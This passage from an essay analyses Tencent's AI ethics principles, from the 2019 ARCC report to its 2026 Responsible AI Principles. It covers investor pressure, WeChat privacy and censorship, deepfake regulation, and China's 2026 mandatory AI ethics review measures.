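Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, argue more boldly that the committee's eight principles and the requirements of the European Union's expert group on AI use similar words for different aims. In their view, the EU group protects individuals against known harms, whereas the Chinese committee, influenced by Confucian ideas of harmony, guides developers towards the good of society. They see the same difference in the wording: the EU group says AI "must" be fair and requires transparency, while the Chinese committee says AI should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" and wants developers to keep improving transparency.

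The point about transparency is accurate, but the one about fairness depends on the translation. In DigiChina's version, the committee wants to "eliminate bias and discrimination", without the qualifier "as much as possible". Fung and Etienne may have used another English text, such as the *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which China Daily published under the committee's name. Even in DigiChina's version, developers are to eliminate bias by "continuously" raising their technical level, so there is some basis for reading this as a gradual process. The European "must" is also weaker than it sounds, because the EU group's guidelines were voluntary.

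The contrast does not hold for Tencent. Its report says without qualification that developers should "identify, solve and eliminate" bias and "ensure" the right to know. It hedges elsewhere, saying that AI should be available to "as many people as possible" and that explanations are due "where appropriate". The rights it gives individuals fit badly with a picture of Chinese AI ethics as collective. Its clause on superintelligence fits badly with Fung and Etienne's claim that the Chinese approach deals with what AI is doing now and not with what it might become. Their account may be right about the committee, but it is not a reliable guide to what a Chinese company would write.

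Softer wording is sometimes better. The Beijing principles' "as fair as possible" is a more realistic instruction than "eliminate bias", because definitions of fairness conflict.

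## Did the report bind Tencent, and what followed it?

The 2019 report had no legal force, and there is no sign that Tencent adopted it as an internal rule. But the company later used the four ARCC principles to guide at least one compulsory policy. Chinese regulators have since required several things that the principles only recommended.

### Who could speak for Tencent?

In July 2019, probably the month the report came out, Zhou wrote that Tencent Research Institute could not represent Tencent. In Schneider's translation, he complains that the public relations department had never fully explained Tech for Good, and says that only the words of Ma and one or two others were decisive. By that standard, a report from the institute and a laboratory was advice to the rest of the company.

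The principles had better backing than the report. Ma chose the four adjectives himself, and Zhou read Ma's 4 May post as his first approval of the institute's efforts. But Ma endorsed only those adjectives and a slogan. The institute added the right to challenge a decision, the impact assessments and the explanations for users, and there is no evidence that Ma told product teams to provide them.

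Tencent also had no obvious body to enforce its ARCC principles. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, the global survey of June 2019, the company did not appear to have an internal ethics board to review its AI, though it could have had one without announcing it. A board might not have lasted anyway. The survey also describes how Google set up a committee of AI ethics experts in 2019 and soon disbanded it, apparently because the public and its own employees objected to one member.

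### What an investor asked for

EOS, the part of the asset manager Federated Hermes that presses companies to behave better, raised AI ethics with Tencent in January 2019. According to Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023), EOS first asked the company to cover the subject in its next environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. In May 2019 it recommended that Tencent adopt its own principles for the ethical use of AI. Ma had named such principles the year before, so EOS either had not noticed them or did not regard them as company policy.

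Tencent did some of what EOS wanted. In 2021 it published a report on explainable AI, which EOS calls the first of its kind in China. It also led development of two industry standards in Shenzhen, on face recognition and on cybersecurity for minors. But it would not list all its ethical uses of AI, which it thought would be burdensome.

The most important change came in 2023, when Tencent introduced an AI Data Security Management Policy, which requires all its businesses, among other things, to minimise the data they use and to obey the law. EOS says the four ARCC principles guide the policy. This is the best evidence that ARCC gained some force inside Tencent, although the policy came about five years after Ma named the principles and covers only how AI systems handle data. EOS connects the policy with ARCC, not with the 2019 report. Its account is probably generous, since Tencent checked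 the facts and EOS had an interest in showing that its own work had succeeded.

### Do principles without enforcement do any good?

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether such documents affect what people in AI decide. His answer was "No, most often not." Someone who ignores a guideline may be embarrassed or lose membership of a professional body, but there are few other consequences. Hagendorff thought this weakness was part of the appeal for companies. By writing guidelines, they suggest to legislators that they can govern themselves and that no specific laws are necessary. They can also calm their critics without changing the practices being criticized.

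Tencent's principles were not among the 21, and Hagendorff discussed implementation in theory, without following particular companies over time. His description still fits ARCC fairly well, since Tencent published the principles with no penalty for breaking them.

Tencent replies that ethics is only the first layer of rules, with regulation and criminal law to follow. Si (2020) repeated this in a speech, saying that AI needed laws and regulations as well as ethical norms to become "knowable, controllable, usable and reliable", another translation of Ma's four words. Ma had asked the legislature for AI rules in March 2019. It would therefore be unfair to say that Tencent offered ethics as a complete substitute for law. But its executives differed in emphasis. According to the marketing site WARC, Lau told the *Financial Times* that Tech for Good came from the idea that goodness arises within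 the individual and is not enforced by governments.

The reply also assumes that the law will strengthen the ethics. On WeChat, it often does the opposite.

### Privacy and free expression on WeChat

ARCC includes a promise to protect privacy and respect people's "rights and freedoms". Lau went further in the same interview and said Tencent must "uphold our integrity above the requirements of the law". WARC pointed out that the Chinese authorities frequently required WeChat to censor posts they considered politically sensitive. Schneider wrote, without giving evidence, that the police "clearly have access to chat records", although Tencent said it did not store messages.

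EOS had similar worries. In 2020 it cited reports of inappropriate surveillance of WeChat accounts registered to foreign users. In May 2023 it raised an allegation by Sustainalytics, a firm that rates companies for investors. Sustainalytics alleged that Tencent's content moderation and sharing of user data with the Chinese government breached a principle of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme. Under that principle, companies should not be complicit in human rights abuses.

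Tencent answered that it held itself to "the highest standards of data security and user privacy protection" and tried to obey the law in every country where it operated. Under its policy, it verifies each government request for WeChat data and complies if the request is valid. Sustainalytics later moved Tencent from "medium risk" to "low risk", citing improvements such as a data-protection task force and regular privacy assessments. These measures should help prevent careless or greedy uses of data, but they do little to protect users whose messages the police can lawfully demand.

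EOS had also asked for regular figures on government requests, and by December 2023 Tencent had not published any. Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026) says that lawyers help the company respond to requests and that the company tells users about them where the law and "conditions" permit. The report's privacy chapter still gives no figures. Elsewhere the company endorses the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression, but it also bans "illegal and harmful" content from its platforms. In China, illegal content includes political speech that the Covenant would normally protect.

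A company in China cannot simply refuse a lawful order to delete a post, so a stricter ethics code would not have solved this. But Tencent could have been more open in its principles about the limits the state places on them, and it could publish figures, at least for its users abroad.

### The 2020 white paper

On 10 July 2020, about a year after the ethics report, Si launched *Tencent AI White Paper: Massive Intelligence*, the company's first comprehensive account of its AI work. It covers technology, applications and the future economy as well as safeguards. Si's launch speech was mostly about growth. He compared AI to water and electricity and hoped it would speed China's recovery from the pandemic.

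Si acknowledged more openly than ARCC had that AI would replace some jobs in the short term and might even cause structural unemployment. He also praised a Tencent system that recognised number plates in residential communities early in the pandemic. It flagged cars from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, but kept a white list of Hubei cars that had not been there recently. The list was sensible because a number plate doesn't reliably show where a car has been. But Si did not explain how drivers wrongly left off the list could complain, although ARCC's right to challenge decisions was meant for people in that position.

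The white paper attracted most attention abroad for its treatment of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI. Hao (2020), in *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*, reported that Tencent called them a "highly creative and groundbreaking technology" and urged regulators to "be prudent". This request has a reasonable basis, since the same methods can dub a film or restore a lost voice. Hagendorff would also have predicted that a company that supports regulation in general would ask regulators to hold back on a technology it hopes to profit from.

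Binding rules soon followed. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules by the law firm Han Kun, dates those on "deep synthesis", the official term that covers deepfakes, to January 2023. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must register their algorithms. Under a later regulation, Tencent puts visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content and adds a notice when it detects such content without a label. China has allowed the technology under supervision, which is close to what Tencent wanted, but there is no evidence that the report influenced the rules.

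The law also later addressed some of Si's 2019 complaints. Since March 2022, companies have been barred from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. They must also explain the basic logic behind personalised recommendations and let people turn them off. Ethical principles did not prevent such laws, if Chinese technology companies had hoped they would.

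### Tencent's current principles

Tencent formally released five Responsible AI Principles in its April 2026 ESG report. The table compares their wording on Tencent's website with ARCC.

| Current principle | What survives from ARCC | What is gone | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should always serve humanity, in line with Tech for Good | AI for human benefit | Access for as many people as possible; dignity, rights and freedoms; AGI and superintelligence | An explicit link to the company's mission |
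| Manage risks in privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and misuse | Privacy, security and fairness | Standards for training data; the demand to "eliminate" bias | A continuously revised framework for managing risk |
| Identify and respond to risks from research to operation | Precautions and limits on use | The requirement that benefits substantially outweigh risks | "Safety red lines"; rapid response to emergencies |
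| Tell users what AI can and cannot do | Information about a system's purpose and limits | The right to challenge decisions and get relief; fuller information for regulators | "Identifiers", such as labels on AI content |
| Work with others on technical standards and responsible AI | Cooperation beyond one company | The range of rules from social convention to international law | Contributions to technical communities |

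The new principles are written as statements of what "we" do, whereas ARCC set out what AI developers in general should do. Tencent's board also approved the report that contains the new principles. Zhou's objection to the institute no longer applies, because these principles clearly represent the company's position.

In exchange, Tencent promises less to individuals, though Chinese law provides some of the missing protection. Since November 2021, the Personal Information Protection Law has let people refuse a decision that greatly affects them if a machine alone made it. ARCC also covered decisions that a machine merely assisted.

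The wording also makes a breach hard to prove. Almost any company that discusses risk could truthfully say, "We continuously refine our AI risk governance framework." A red line could be a much stronger commitment, because it implies that Tencent would stop a project that crossed it. In the opening letter of *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, Tencent's report on social value, Ma compares safety measures to the guardrails and signs on a road. But neither his letter nor the principles list the red lines, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Tencent has kept to them.

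Tencent has not said that the new principles replace ARCC, and some of the missing ideas appear elsewhere. Ma's letter discusses how to prepare for AGI, and the same report describes people and AI as living in symbiosis. But the principles do not include ARCC's four words, and none of these documents credits the 2019 report.

### Who checks Tencent's AI now?

Tencent uses AI in more than 700 product applications. An AI Technical Committee of technical leads from its business groups assesses the security of AI projects and advises on their governance. The committee supervises working groups on subjects such as trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms, and their work includes ethics. Before a model launches, technical, security, operations and legal staff review it together. After launch, Tencent uses automated monitoring and manual sampling to check the model's accuracy, stability and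 fairness.

The committee is an improvement on 2019, when outsiders could find no such body, but it still consists mainly of engineers judging their colleagues' work. By contrast, senior executives lead Tencent's privacy committee.

In December 2024 Tencent also signed the safety commitments of the AIIA, the industry alliance that had drafted the Joint Pledge in 2019. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), signatories should set up safety and risk teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and carry out safety research. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed, according to China Daily, but the commitments remain voluntary.

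On 3 April 2026, ten Chinese government departments issued trial measures that made ethics review mandatory for AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or public order. The measures took effect at once. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides an unofficial translation. A company doing such work must set up an ethics committee that can act independently and includes experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Tencent's committee, which the company describes as a group of technical leads, would not meet this requirement by itself.

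The person in charge of a project must submit its data sources, algorithms, likely users and a plan for handling ethical risks. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, based on human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy. It generally reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend them. These criteria overlap as heavily with the government committee's 2019 principles as with ARCC, so they are not evidence of Tencent's influence. Like the earlier documents, the measures do not specify which definition of fairness to use.

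Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts the authorities appoint: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can influence public opinion; and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at risk. WeChat's recommendation algorithms seem to be the second kind. But a project can skip the expert review if it already needs registration or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and those rules include ethical requirements. Much of Tencent's consumer AI may therefore need review only by the company's own committee.

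Penalties come from existing laws on data, cybersecurity and scientific research. In May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected regions to work out how reviews should operate, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The reviews will not necessarily protect WeChat users from the state. The committees are to confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order", according to the introduction to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft.
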